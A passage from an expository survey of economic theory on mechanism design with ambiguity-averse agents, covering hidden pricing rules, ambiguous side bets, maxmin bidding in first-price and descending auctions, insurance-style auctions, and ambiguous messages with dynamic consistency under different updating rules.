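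This result depends on extreme pessimism. A buyer who values the object at 100 and reports 1 gains 99 unless the seller sealed the one rule that refuses a report of 1. If he assigns no single rule a probability above 90%, he expects to gain at least 9.9 by lying, so he lies. Long lists of rules are also hard to write down. The 2017 published version of Di Tillio and colleagues' work adds a class of ambiguous rules that are easier to put into practice and still earn the seller more than the best clear rule.

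### Questions that have nothing to do with the object

The seller's loss depends on how likely any single report is, so she gains by splitting buyers into more groups, even by traits that don't affect the object's value. Di Tillio and colleagues give an example in which the value is 1 or 3 with equal chances. With only two values, ambiguity doesn't help, and she does best by charging 3, which earns 3/2. Now suppose she also asks about an unrelated detail that splits buyers evenly, such as whether their birthday falls in the first or second half of the year. One rule refuses buyers who report a value of 1 and an early birthday, and another refuses those who report a value of 1 and a late one. Both charge everyone else the reported value. Each rule earns (0 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 7/4, out of a full surplus of 2.

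If the buyer has no such detail to report, the seller can supply one by telling him to draw a random number first. If he draws from a continuous range, she can extract the whole surplus, even if he has only two possible values. Di Tillio and colleagues expect the complexity of such rules to limit this in practice. This result also makes the underlying assumption harder to believe. The buyer knows exactly how he drew the number, so the draw adds no doubt about the object or the seller, yet he gives up his whole surplus because he can imagine a rule that singles out his number.

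### Buyers who are less pessimistic

The seller gains less from a buyer with smooth preferences. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, the buyer's value is 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The best clear rule sells only at a price of 4 and earns 2. The seller's list has two rules, one that doesn't sell to a buyer who reports 1 and one that doesn't sell to a buyer who reports 2. Both charge 1 for the other low report and a high price for a report of 4. Against a maxmin buyer the high price can be 4, and the seller earns 9/4.

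Suppose the buyer has the exponential function from earlier with α = 2 and finds the two rules equally likely. If he values the object at 4 and understates, he gets either 3 or nothing, which he values about as much as a sure 0.35. The seller can therefore charge him about 3.65, and she earns about 2.08. Her gain from hiding the rule is roughly a third of what it is with a maxmin buyer. With these rules, the gain disappears when α falls to about 1.35.

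A strong dislike of ordinary risk can have a similar effect. Steven Matthews showed in 1983 that a seller's share of the surplus approaches 100 percent as a buyer with a continuous range of values becomes increasingly risk averse. In that case the seller sets the odds the buyer faces, whereas a seller using an ambiguous list chooses only which rules are on it. The buyer assigns the weights, which the seller may not know.

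### Several buyers and hidden payments

The version with continuous values extends to auctions. Each rule on the list names one value for each bidder and refuses any bidder who reports the value named for him. Otherwise the highest bidder gets the object and pays what he reported. An honest bidder always gets a payoff of zero, and the worst-case payoff from lying is zero or less, whatever he believes about his rivals. The seller earns the highest of the bidders' values. With a finite number of values this no longer works perfectly, because each refused value occurs with positive probability and refusing it reduces expected revenue.

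Guo (2019), in *Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Transfers*, found another way for the seller to extract the full surplus when bidders have finitely many possible values. The seller discloses the rule for who gets the object and leaves only the payments ambiguous. The method requires bidders' private information to be correlated, so that a bidder can infer something about his rival's value from his own.

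In one of Guo's examples, here with prices filled in, a buyer values the object at 30, 20 or 10, and a rival values it at 5 or 6, so the buyer should always get it. The buyer pays the value he reports. He also makes a side bet with the rival, and the result of the bet depends on the rival's report. The table shows one version of the payments. In the other version, the plus and minus signs are swapped.

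| Buyer's value | His probability that the rival's value is 5 | His side bet if the rival reports 5 | His side bet if the rival reports 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/3 | +60 | −30 |
| 20 | 2/3 | +30 | −60 |
| 10 | 1/2 | −60 | +60 |

An honest buyer expects to break even on his side bet in both versions, so he pays what the object is worth to him. If a buyer with value 30 reports 10, he saves 20 on the price, but he gains 20 on average from the side bet in one version and loses 20 on average in the other. His worst case is 0, the same as if he were honest. Reporting 20 would save him 10, but he might lose 30 on the bet. A buyer with value 20 who reports 10 saves 10 but might lose 20. The rival also has no reason to lie. He and the buyer pay their bets to each other, so the seller always receives the buyer's full value.

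No single version of the pricing rule could do this. The buyer with value 10 assigns even odds to the rival's value, and his belief lies halfway between those of the buyers with values 20 and 30. A bet that breaks even at his odds must therefore favour one of the other two or break even for both, so at least one of them could report 10, pay less and expect no loss on the bet. If the seller hides which of two opposite versions applies, each of them fears the one under which he would expect to lose.

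Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that a seller using a clear rule can be sure of taking the full surplus only if no buyer's belief about the others is a weighted average of the beliefs he would hold at other values. Guo proves that a seller using ambiguous payments can do so if and only if no buyer holds the same belief about the others at two different values, which is a much weaker requirement. With finitely many possible values, almost every correlated distribution meets this condition, but independent values never do.

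With a single buyer, or with bidders whose values are independent, hiding only the payments does not help the seller. If everyone knows who gets the object, the worst version of the rule for any given report is the one with the highest payment, whatever the buyer's value. The seller could announce those highest payments as one clear rule and earn at least as much. In the three-value example, the seller gains from uncertainty about who gets the object, because a refusal hurts a buyer with a high value more than one with a low value.

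Ambiguous payments depend less on extreme pessimism than the rules for a single buyer do, because the seller can offset weaker ambiguity aversion with larger side bets. Guo considers bidders who give weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. They stay honest if α is above 1/2 and the side bets are large enough. At α = 0.6, the bets have to be five times as large as at α = 1. The same increase is enough for a maxmin buyer who thinks the probability of either version lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

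The drawback is that the stakes are high even at the start. The buyer in the example bets up to 60 over an object worth at most 30 to him, and stakes five times as large would reach 300. Buyers who dislike risk or cannot pay such sums would refuse.

Guo also shows that ambiguous payments can help people other than a profit-seeking seller. When two people want to trade and each has private information, a mechanism with clear rules often cannot guarantee an efficient trade that both will join and that needs no outside money. If their information is correlated, ambiguous payments can guarantee such a trade, and the traders may keep the gains themselves.

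### Do real sellers do this?

Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that their results help explain several existing practices. Their main example is the secret reserve price, a minimum that the seller sets but does not tell the bidders. They also mention Google's advertising auctions, used-car auctions in which the auctioneer can call another round of bidding by a rule that buyers do not know, and laws that leave decisions to officials or judges, whose choices citizens find hard to predict. Guo adds Priceline hotel deals, where travellers learn the hotel's name only after paying, and shops where customers scratch a card at the till to find out their discount.

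None of these practices is clear evidence that sellers are exploiting ambiguity aversion. Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge that a secret reserve price can also make sense when everyone is Bayesian. For example, a public minimum keeps out low bids, and when an item can be resold, bidders can learn something about its value from other people's low bids. Keeping the minimum secret lets the low bids in, which may make bidders more confident. A seller who is unsure of an item's value may also want to see the bids before deciding what to accept. A hotel that hides its name may be able to fill empty rooms cheaply without its regular guests noticing the lower price.

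Secret reserves also fit the theory imperfectly. Suppose the winner pays his own bid and the seller has no use for the object. Whatever the bids are, a lower reserve can only let her accept more of them, so she would always choose the lowest reserve on her list, and the equal-payoff condition would fail. For the theory to apply, the seller needs a reason to choose a high reserve, such as a use for the object that bidders cannot judge.

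Katkar and Lucking-Reiley (2001), in *Public Versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, tested whether secret reserves raise revenue by selling 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards on eBay. One card in each pair had a secret reserve and the other had an equally high public minimum bid. The secret reserves made the cards less likely to sell, deterred serious bidders and lowered the expected price. The study also found that some sellers use secret reserves for reasons other than getting a higher price.

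The experiment points to a weakness in the theory. In the models, taking part takes no effort, and an honest buyer joins even if he expects to gain nothing. On eBay, bidding takes time, and a buyer who judges an auction by its worst case may expect too little from one with a secret reserve to bother. A seller facing such buyers would have to leave them enough surplus to make bidding worth the effort. The experiment does not test the theory itself, however, because a secret reserve on a trading card is far from the best ambiguous rule, and some bidders may not have been ambiguity averse.

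## How do auctions extract surplus from bidders who are unsure about their rivals?

A seller creates ambiguity when she hides her pricing rule, but bidders may face ambiguity even when the rules are public, because they often have little idea what the object is worth to their rivals. Some auctions exploit this uncertainty to raise the seller's revenue.

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays what he bid. In a second-price auction, he pays the second-highest bid. In a descending (or Dutch) auction, the price falls until someone stops it and buys. If risk-neutral Bayesian bidders draw their values independently from one known distribution, all three auctions earn the seller the same revenue on average, a result called revenue equivalence. Suppose there are two bidders, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 100 dollars. In the second-price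 auction, each bids his value, since his bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays. The seller receives the lower value, which averages 33.3 dollars. In the first-price auction, each bids half his value, and half of the higher value also averages 33.3 dollars. The descending auction earns the same as the first-price auction, because each bidder again chooses the price at which he will buy.

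### Bidding against feared rivals

Ambiguity about the rival does not affect the second-price auction, because bidding one's value is best whatever the rival does. *Sealed bid auctions with uncertainty averse bidders* (Lo, 1998) works out how this ambiguity changes the first-price auction.

Suppose a bidder has two priors about his rival. Under the even prior, the rival's value is below z dollars with probability z/100. Under the strong prior the probability is (z/100)², so high values are more likely. Suppose also that the rival bids a fraction c of his value. A bidder with value v who bids cz wins if the rival's value is below z. The strong prior makes this least likely for every z, so a maxmin bidder maximises

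(v − cz) × (z/100)²

The best choice is z = 2v/(3c). In equilibrium both bidders follow the same rule, so z = v and c = 2/3. Each therefore bids two thirds of his value, instead of the half he would bid under the uniform prior alone.

In general, Lo's bidder bids

b(v) = v − (1/F_min(v)) ∫₀ᵛ F_min(x) dx

where F_min(x) is the lowest probability that any prior gives to a rival's value below x.

If the even prior is correct, the seller now earns 44.4 on average from the first-price auction and still 33.3 from the second-price one. If the strong prior is correct, the seller earns 53.3 on average from either auction. In this example, the seller gains only when rivals are weaker than the bidders fear.

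The bidders do not notice the loss. A bidder with value 90 bids 60 in the first-price auction, and his worst-case expected payoff is 30 × 0.81 = 24.3, the same as in the second-price auction. At the even odds, however, he gets 27 on average in the first-price auction and 40.5 in the second-price auction. Lo found a similar pattern for one family of priors, where the first-price auction is better for some parties and worse for none if they all judge by their worst cases.

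*Ambiguity Aversion in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Salo and Weber, 1995) uses ambiguity aversion to explain why laboratory bids tend to exceed the risk-neutral prediction. However, *Sealed bid auctions with ambiguity* (Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren, 2007) reports lower first-price bids under ambiguity.

### Selling insurance to the bidders

In both of these auctions, a bidder's payoff depends on how strong his rival turns out to be. *Optimal auctions with ambiguity* (Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape, 2006) shows that the seller can earn more by removing that dependence, which amounts to selling the bidder insurance against strong rivals.

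Suppose the seller believes that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each bidder puts a weight of 0.8 on that belief and 0.2 on the possibility that his rival's value could come from any distribution. Economists call this ε-contamination (here, ε = 0.2). In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 80 would gain 32 on average if values were spread evenly. In his worst case, the unknown distribution always produces a rival who outbids him, so he values the auction at 0.8 × 32 = 25.6.

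The seller can offer the bidder 25.6, win or lose, in exchange for whatever he gains in the auction. He is indifferent to the offer, and she expects to make 6.4 from it. She thinks a strong rival is less likely than he fears, so both are willing to make this bet.

The seller also has to keep bidders with other values from reporting 80 to get the same deal. The extra payment she collects from a bidder who reports 80 is the gain that an honest bidder with that value would have made, minus 25.6. Since 25.6 is the lowest average gain under any of the bidder's priors, the extra payment averages zero or more under all of them, so a false report of 80 is no more attractive than before.

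If the seller insures every bidder in this way, her average revenue rises from 33.3 to 40. A reserve price can raise it further. With Bayesian bidders, the best reserve is 50, which gives her average revenue of 41.7. With insured bidders, the best reserve is 44.4, which gives her 45.3. Because this reserve is lower, the object also goes unsold less often. As ε approaches 1, the best reserve falls to zero and the seller takes the whole surplus.

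The seller would gain nothing from these bidders' ambiguity aversion in an ordinary first-price auction. The 0.2 reduces a bidder's chance of winning by the same fraction at almost every bid, so the best bid does not change.

Bose and colleagues describe one auction that carries out the optimal scheme. The highest bidder above the reserve wins and pays his bid, and everyone who bid above the reserve receives a gift that grows with his bid. In the example, a bidder with value 80 bids 80 and receives a gift of 17.7. If he wins, he pays what the object is worth to him, so his payoff is 17.7 whether he wins or loses.

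Eric Maskin and John Riley showed in 1984 that when bidders are averse to risk rather than ambiguity, the seller generally does better by leaving all but the highest-value bidders exposed to some risk.

Sellers rarely run auctions that fully insure bidders, though Bose and colleagues mention that the Amsterdam auction, which offers a losing bidder a premium, comes close. They call this gap between theory and practice a puzzle, and suggest that the maxmin rule may describe bidders badly or that ambiguity may matter little in real markets.

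### A falling price and secret offers

The insured bidder with value 100 in the example still keeps 32 dollars. In *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity*, Bose and Daripa (2009) show that a modified descending auction can take almost all of that too when bidders' beliefs are modeled by ε-contamination.

1. The seller announces a long list of falling prices and commits to it.
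2. At each price, she picks one of the two bidders at random and secretly offers him the object.
3. If he refuses, she secretly offers it to the other bidder at the same price.
4. If both refuse, she moves to the next price.

A bidder who accepts price p gets v − p for certain. If he waits for the price to drop by Δ, he might get v − p + Δ, but a maxmin bidder assigns probability at least ε to his rival buying first. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − ε)(v − p + Δ), and he accepts once v − p reaches Δ(1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.2 and price steps of 50 cents, he accepts by the time his gain reaches 2 dollars. Since he refused the previous price, his gain when he accepts is below 2.50 dollars.

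The seller can make Δ as small as she likes, so she can reduce the bidder's gain almost to nothing even if ε is tiny. Smaller steps don't help her in this way with a Bayesian bidder. Consider an ordinary descending auction with evenly spread values, where a bidder with value $80 faces a price of $40. If he waits for the price to drop by 50 cents, he loses the item only if a rival's value is between $79 and $80, which has probability 1/80. Since he would gain $40 by buying now, waiting has an expected loss of $40/80, or 50 cents, which equals what he would save. With smaller steps, the expected loss shrinks in proportion.

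In Bose and Daripa's numerical example, scaled to 100 dollars, the prices start at 95, 94.5 and 94. A bidder with value 100 buys at the first price and keeps a surplus of 5. Bidders who buy at the next few prices keep at most about 2.4. With this formula, the seller needs about 560 prices to get down to 5 dollars.

The seller has to make the offers sequentially. If the seller asked both bidders at once and tossed a coin when both accepted, a bidder who accepted would no longer have a sure gain, and the seller could not extract the full surplus.

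The scheme depends on how a bidder revises his beliefs when an offer arrives. Bose and Daripa assume prior-by-prior updating, in which he applies Bayes' rule to each of his priors separately. In their example, a bidder with two priors gains 10 by accepting the current price or 15 by accepting the next one.

| | No offer reaches him | Only the first offer would reach him | Both offers would reach him |
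|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Prior 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before the auction, the bidder plans to wait, because in the worst case waiting is worth 15 × 0.10 = 1.5 and accepting the first offer is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1. When the first offer arrives, he can rule out the first column, so accepting is now worth 10 for certain. Under prior 2 the second offer reaches him only half the time, so waiting is worth 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, and he accepts.

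His preferences therefore violate dynamic consistency, which requires that he still want to follow the plan he judged best beforehand. Bose and Daripa's bidders foresee that they will change their minds but cannot commit to their original plans. If they could, they would keep at least as much surplus as in the best single-round auction. The seller's extra profit therefore comes from making them reconsider at every price. Another updating rule would be just as profitable for her, provided it keeps the priors under which the rival is about to buy.

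### The ordinary descending auction

Bose and Daripa's result also needs a very large set of priors. For any narrow band of values, however low, some prior must put a fixed weight on the rival's value falling there. In *Robust bidding and revenue in descending price auctions*, Auster and Kellner (2022) studied an ordinary descending auction with two maxmin bidders whose priors are smooth and exclude such extremes.

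As the price falls, a bidder learns that his rival's value is not very high, and he then worries that the rival is about to stop the auction. For a prior with distribution F and density f, the ratio f/F measures that danger. At each moment the bidder uses the prior with the highest f/F, which may change as the price falls. Auster and Kellner construct a single distribution F̃ that has the highest f/F at every value, and show that the bidder bids as if F̃ were his only prior. His bid follows Lo's formula with F̃ in place of F_min.

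An example that is not from their paper shows the difference between the first-price and descending auctions. Suppose a bidder considers two priors possible: the even prior, which is uniform from 0 to 100, and a middling prior, under which the rival's value is below 100x with probability 3x² − 2x³. A bidder with value 60 bids 35.2 in the first-price auction but stops the price at 36.7 in the descending auction. By then he knows that the rival's value is at most 60, and he fears that it is just below. Given that the rival's value is below 60, the probability that it is between 50 and 60 is 0.17 under the even prior and 0.23 under the middling prior.

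The table shows the seller's average revenue when each prior is correct.

| Correct prior | Second-price | First-price | Descending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| Middling | 37.1 | 36.1 | 37.4 |

If the middling prior is correct, the first-price auction earns less than the second-price auction. A bidder who fears the even prior at higher bids expects less gain from raising his bid slightly, so he bids further below his value. Lo's ranking of the two auctions therefore depends on the set of priors. *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition* cites a 2012 proof by Bodoh-Creed that neither auction earns more in general.

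The descending auction's advantage is more robust. Auster and Kellner prove that every bidder bids at least as much in the descending auction as in the first-price auction. Bids are equal for all values only if a single prior has the highest f/F throughout. In Lo's example above, the strong prior does, so bids are two thirds in the descending auction too. Since F̃ has at least as high an f/F as any prior in the set, bids in the descending auction are also at least as high as those of Bayesian bidders who hold any one of those priors. If the true distribution is in the set, revenue equivalence then implies that the seller earns at least as much as in a second-price auction.

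The results of Auster and Kellner and of Bose and Daripa are compatible. With smooth priors the seller cannot take the full surplus, but her revenue from the ordinary descending auction approaches the full surplus if the bidders' set of priors includes ones with ever narrower peaks around every value. Both results require that bidders cannot stick to their initial plan. If they update in a way that preserves dynamic consistency, the descending auction raises the same revenue as the first-price auction.

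Auster and Kellner cite a field experiment by David Lucking-Reiley, published in 1999, in which descending auctions of trading cards earned about 30 percent more than first-price auctions. Part of the gap came from differences in the number of participants. The rest fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure whether the bidders were ambiguity averse.

In *Revenue effects of ambiguity in multi-unit auctions*, Bougt, Ghosh and Liu found that when several identical objects are sold, an auction in which each winner pays his own bid raises the most revenue if the set of priors is rich enough. An auction in which all winners pay the highest losing bid raises the least.

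### How cautious can the seller be?

No bidder bids less in the descending auction than in the first-price auction, so its advantage to the seller requires no assumption about her beliefs. The insurance result requires that she consider no prior that the bidders rule out. Even a seller with the same set of priors as the bidders can gain from insuring them, because she fears weak bidders while each bidder fears a strong rival.

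Bose and Daripa assume a seller with a single prior. However, the price in their auction stays close to the highest value whichever distribution that value was drawn from. The seller does not need to know the distribution exactly, but she does need to know a lower bound on ε.

If the seller is ambiguity averse and the bidders are Bayesian, the bidders insure the seller instead. Bose and colleagues show that she can set payments so that she gets the same total whatever the bidders' values are. With evenly spread values, she can take the second-price auction and have each bidder pay 16.7, plus his own expected payment in that auction, minus his rival's. If the bidders' values are 80 and 50, one pays 36.2 and the other receives 2.8, so she gets 33.3, as she would with any other pair of values. The bidders expect to pay the same as before, so they have no objection, and the seller makes her revenue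 certain without taking any surplus from them.

*Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers* (Baik and Hwang, 2022) shows that an ambiguity-averse seller should prefer a first-price auction to a second-price one. Her worst case puts extra weight on low bidder values, and a bidder who beats a weak rival pays little in a second-price auction but still pays his own bid in a first-price one.

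## What happens when an agent updates on an ambiguous message?

In the auction with secret offers, the seller profits because each offer changes a bidder's beliefs and leads him to abandon his original plan. Those bidders were unsure about their rivals from the outset, but a designer can also change the plans of an agent who starts with precise beliefs by sending him a message whose meaning he does not know.

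### How a message can widen beliefs

The agent updates prior by prior, as the bidders in that auction do. A message m turns each prior P in his set into

P(A | m) = P(A and m) / P(m)

He drops any prior that had ruled the message out.

Suppose a player believes that another player is type θ with probability 2/3 and type θ′ with probability 1/3. The designer learns the other player's type and shows the first player a green or red light, using one of two codes without telling him which. Under the plain code, green means θ and red means θ′. The reversed code swaps these meanings. If he sees green, the other player is certainly θ under the plain code and certainly θ′ under the reversed one, so his probability for θ changes from 2/3 to the set {0, 1}. Red has the same effect.

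Statisticians call it dilation when the set of beliefs gets wider whichever message arrives. It cannot happen to a Bayesian agent. If he gives the plain code probability a, his belief in θ is 2a/(1 + a) after green and 2(1 − a)/(2 − a) after red. Weighted by the probability of each light, these beliefs average to his prior of 2/3, so they cannot both be lower than it. A maxmin agent uses a different worst case for each light, the reversed code after green and the plain code after red.

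### Telling the truth for fear of the worst

*Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices* (Bose and Renou, 2011) uses this effect in a mechanism. Two players each know their own type, and the designer wants to choose an efficient outcome for every pair of types. A player of type θ′ always does best to report his type truthfully. The table shows what a player of type θ gets if the other player tells the truth.

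| Report | Other is θ | Other is θ′ | Value beforehand | Worst case after either light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ (truth) | 2 | 1 | 5/3 | 1 |
| θ′ (lie) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If the designer only asked for reports, this player would lie, so she adds a round of messages. Each player first reports his type in private, and then sees a light that depends on the other's report, according to a code he does not know. Both then report again, and only these second reports determine the outcome. After either light, lying is worth 0 at worst and telling the truth is worth 1, so the player tells the truth. He also has no reason to lie in the first round, because that report affects only the other player's light, and the other player will tell the truth whichever light he sees.

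A coin toss does not help him here, although it would help the worker choosing between the left and right jobs. If he tells the truth with probability s, his worst case is that the other player is θ′, which gives him s, so he does best by always telling the truth (s = 1).

The player can be led to tell the truth by beliefs less extreme than {0, 1}. If π is the lowest probability he gives to θ after a light, telling the truth is worth 1 + π and lying is worth 3π, so he tells the truth whenever π is at most 1/2. If he puts the probability of the plain code between q and 1 − q, then π is 2q/(1 + q), which is at most 1/2 when q is at most 1/3. A range from 1/3 to 2/3 is therefore enough.

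### The same reversal with an urn

Bose and Renou restate the agent's problem as a choice between bets. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 60 are marked θ and 30 are marked θ′. Either all the θ balls are green and all the θ′ balls are red, or the other way round. Bet A pays 2 for a θ ball and 1 for a θ′ ball. Bet B pays 3 for a θ ball and 0 for a θ′ ball. Someone draws a ball, and the agent sees its colour before he bets.

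Before the draw he can compare four plans.

| Plan | θ balls are green | θ balls are red | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B whatever the colour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A whatever the colour | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| A if green, B if red | 4/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 |
| B if green, A if red | 7/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Before he sees the colour, the best plan is to choose B whatever it turns out to be. Once he sees it, he prefers A, whichever colour it is. Seeing the colour changes his choice even though he does not know how colours match marks and so learns nothing he could act on.

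The table also shows that, beforehand, he values betting blind at 2, because he would choose B. If he knows that he will see the colour and then switch to A, he values the bet at 5/3. He would therefore pay up to 1/3 to avoid seeing the colour, or to bind himself to B in advance. A Bayesian agent would never pay to avoid free information about a bet. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) makes the general point that an agent who will depart from his plan after some piece of news would rather choose without hearing it.

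In the two-player game, a player would pay up to 1/3 to avoid seeing a light if the other player still told the truth. But if neither saw a light, both would be tempted to lie. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player of type θ would lie a quarter of the time and expect a payoff of 3/2. He expects 5/3 when the lights lead both players to tell the truth, so the ambiguous messages help the players as a pair.

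### What a designer can implement with ambiguous messages

A social choice function assigns an outcome to every combination of types. If players have precise priors and the rules are clear, a designer can implement such a function only if telling the truth is best for every player under his prior. With ambiguous messages, telling the truth need only be best for each player given some set of beliefs that she can produce from his prior. Bose and Renou show which sets she can produce. If a player's belief about the others does not depend on his own type, she can produce any finite set of beliefs, as long as his prior is a weighted average of them with positive weight on each.

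To produce a set of beliefs, she starts with one clear code in which each message leads to one of the beliefs she wants. She then creates more codes by reassigning the messages, so that any message could lead to any of those beliefs. For example, she could show green whenever the other player is θ′ and a quarter of the time when he is θ. Green would then lower the belief in θ from 2/3 to 1/3, and red would raise it to 1. If she adds a second code with the colours swapped, either colour leaves the player with the set {1/3, 1}. Telling the truth is now worth 4/3 at worst, and lying is worth 1.

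This version also works on an agent who uses maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors under which the message was most likely. Green has probability 1/2 under both codes, so the agent cannot discard either. In the original version, green is twice as likely under the plain code, so an agent who saw green would keep only that code and conclude that the other player is θ. He would conclude the same after seeing red, and would lie in both cases.

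Without ambiguous messages, the designer gains nothing here by hiding the final rule. If she wants one particular outcome for each pair of types, every rule on her list must produce it when players report honestly. A player who lies gets the outcome meant for the type he imitates, which is also the same under every rule, so not knowing the rule doesn't deter him. The sellers who gained by hiding a pricing rule did not need one particular outcome, so one version of the rule could refuse a buyer whom another version served. Bose and Renou suggest that this may be why voting systems and school allocation schemes usually have clear rules. They give the European Central Bank's weekly tenders as an example of where ambiguity might enter, since the tenders follow precise regulations but come after less formal communication with banks about their liquidity needs. They do not claim that the central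 bank uses ambiguity in this way.

The designer's aim can be benign. The *Supplement to "Mechanism Design with Ambiguous Communication Devices"* (Bose and Renou, 2014) considers two people who each gain 1 from a project and privately know their own cost of building it. The designer wants the person with the lower cost to build it and the other to pay the builder half of that cost. If the rules are clear, people misstate their costs. The designer therefore shifts each person's reported cost by an unknown amount before telling it to the other, so any number could stand for any cost. Someone whose cost is 0.8 bears at most 0.4 if he is honest. If he claims 1.2, the other's cost might be just below that, and he would have to pay almost 0.6.

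A player can sometimes defeat ambiguous messages by tossing a coin. Suppose a player of type θ gets 1 if his report matches the other's type and 0 otherwise, and he believes with probability 1/3 that the other is θ. Choosing his report by coin toss guarantees him an expected payoff of 1/2. He would report honestly only if every message left his lowest belief in θ at 1/2 or more, which is impossible because his beliefs must average 1/3. Bose and Renou solve this problem by asking him again if he reports θ′. He can then insist on θ′, which gives him 0 in the worst case, or switch back to θ, which now gives him 0 for certain. He is willing to switch back, and because he foresees this, he no longer gains from tossing the coin. It is not known whether a designer can always remove the gain from coin tosses in this way.

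### Taking the whole surplus

A seller can use the same device to take the whole surplus. Bose and Renou show this for a seller who can produce any quantity at a rising cost and faces two buyers, each with a high or low value per unit. Suppose the values are 4 and 3, equally likely and independent across buyers, and producing Q units costs Q²/2. To maximise the surplus, she should produce 4 units if either buyer has the high value and sell them to that buyer, or split them if both do. If both have the low value, she should produce 3 units and split them. She charges each buyer the full value he reports.

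A buyer who reports his value honestly gains nothing. If a buyer with the high value claims the low one, he gets 1.5 units at a price of 3 when the other buyer's value is low, for a gain of 1.5, and no units when it is high. Lying gains him 0.75 on average, so he would normally lie. But after he sees an ambiguous light about the other buyer, his worst case is that the other's value is certainly high. He then has no reason to lie, because lying would gain him nothing in that case.

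The seller earns 7.125 on average, the whole surplus. The best clear mechanism would earn her 6.5 and leave the buyers 0.5 between them. She can still do better than that with less pessimistic buyers. If they put the probability of the plain code between q and 1 − q, lying is worth 1.5q after either light, and a discount of that size for the high value keeps them honest. She then earns 7.125 − 1.5q, which exceeds 6.5 if q is below about 0.42.

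Bose and Renou extend the result to two or more buyers and any finite number of values. Unlike hidden pricing rules and hidden payments, ambiguous messages don't require values to be continuous or correlated, but they do require a second buyer, because the messages one buyer receives are about another.

### Three ways to update, and what each gives up

Hanany and Klibanoff define dynamic consistency narrowly. After an event, the plan the agent chose beforehand must still be at least as good as any available plan that would have led to the same results if the event had not happened.

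They use another urn to show why ambiguity makes this hard. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow, with between 30 and 50 red. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is yellow, and lets him bet on black or red for a prize of 1. In one problem, a yellow ball pays nothing, so the agent's best plan is to bet on black, which wins with probability 1/3, while red might win with a probability of only 1/4. In the other problem, a yellow ball pays 1 whichever bet he makes, so his best plan is to bet on red, because red and yellow together make up exactly 80 balls.

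Once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, the two problems are identical. If he considers only what can still happen, he must make the same bet in both and so abandon one of his plans. With prior-by-prior updating, he bets on black in both, because black's lowest probability of winning, 4/9, is higher than red's, 3/7.

An agent who keeps prior-by-prior updating therefore has to accept reversals. Bose and Renou assume that he foresees them and chooses the best plan he will actually carry out, and their mechanism works on this kind of agent.

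Hanany and Klibanoff instead have the agent apply Bayes' rule only to priors that support what he had planned to do. If he planned to bet on black, for example, he keeps only the priors that now make black at least as likely as red. In the 90-ball urn, where he planned B whatever the colour, he keeps only the composition in which the θ balls are the colour he sees. He is then certain that the ball is θ and sticks to B, so the designer's messages have no effect.

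The drawback is that the agent's beliefs now depend on his plans as well as on the evidence. In a variant of the 120-ball problem, he can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 on either black or red. To keep to his plan, he must then put the probability of black at 19/36 or more if he had planned to bet on black, and at 17/36 or less if he had planned to bet on red, so the same news can lead to two sets of beliefs that do not overlap. The rule also ensures only that he keeps to the plan he chose. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of this kind can preserve his whole ranking of the available plans. However, *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for the rule that are easy to implement.

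Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, prove that a maxmin agent who ignores what can no longer happen is dynamically consistent if and only if his set of priors is rectangular and he updates it prior by prior. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by combining beliefs about the next piece of news from one prior in the set with beliefs about what follows from that news from others.

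In the 90-ball urn, the probability of green is 2/3 or 1/3, green balls may be all θ or all θ′, and so may red balls. By Epstein and Schneider's definition, a rectangular set must contain all eight combinations, including one in which every ball is θ′. Bose and Renou list only four of the eight, which lead to the same choice. An agent with the full set values A at 1 and B at 0 before he sees the colour, so he plans to choose A and does. He avoids a reversal only because he now doubts that 60 of the 90 balls are θ, which he knew before. If he widens his beliefs this way because he has heard that an ambiguous message is coming, the designer still gets the honest report she wanted.

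A set is also rectangular only for a particular sequence of news. If a designer sends a message the agent did not allow for when he formed his beliefs, reversals can occur again. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a similar condition for agents with smooth preferences.

A Bewley agent does not face this choice, because he prefers an option only if it is better under every prior. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, found that prior-by-prior updating keeps such agents' plans dynamically consistent in markets. In Bose and Renou's example, a Bewley player would prefer to lie before the message and could not rank lying and honesty after it. The designer gains nothing from ambiguous messages if she needs honesty to be better under every belief, but she gains as much as she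 would with a maxmin player if the player chooses honesty whenever he cannot rank his options.

Bose and Renou state that ambiguous messages can achieve what clear rules cannot only if players are dynamically inconsistent in some form. The inconsistency can be mild. Suppose a liar in their example got 1 instead of 0 when the other player was θ′. Before seeing the light, he would value lying at 7/3 and telling the truth at 5/3. After either light, both would be worth 1 at worst. He would become indifferent but never prefer the truth, so Hanany and Klibanoff's condition would hold. The mechanism would still work if he broke the tie in the designer's favour.

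## When does ambiguous evidence persuade better than clear evidence?

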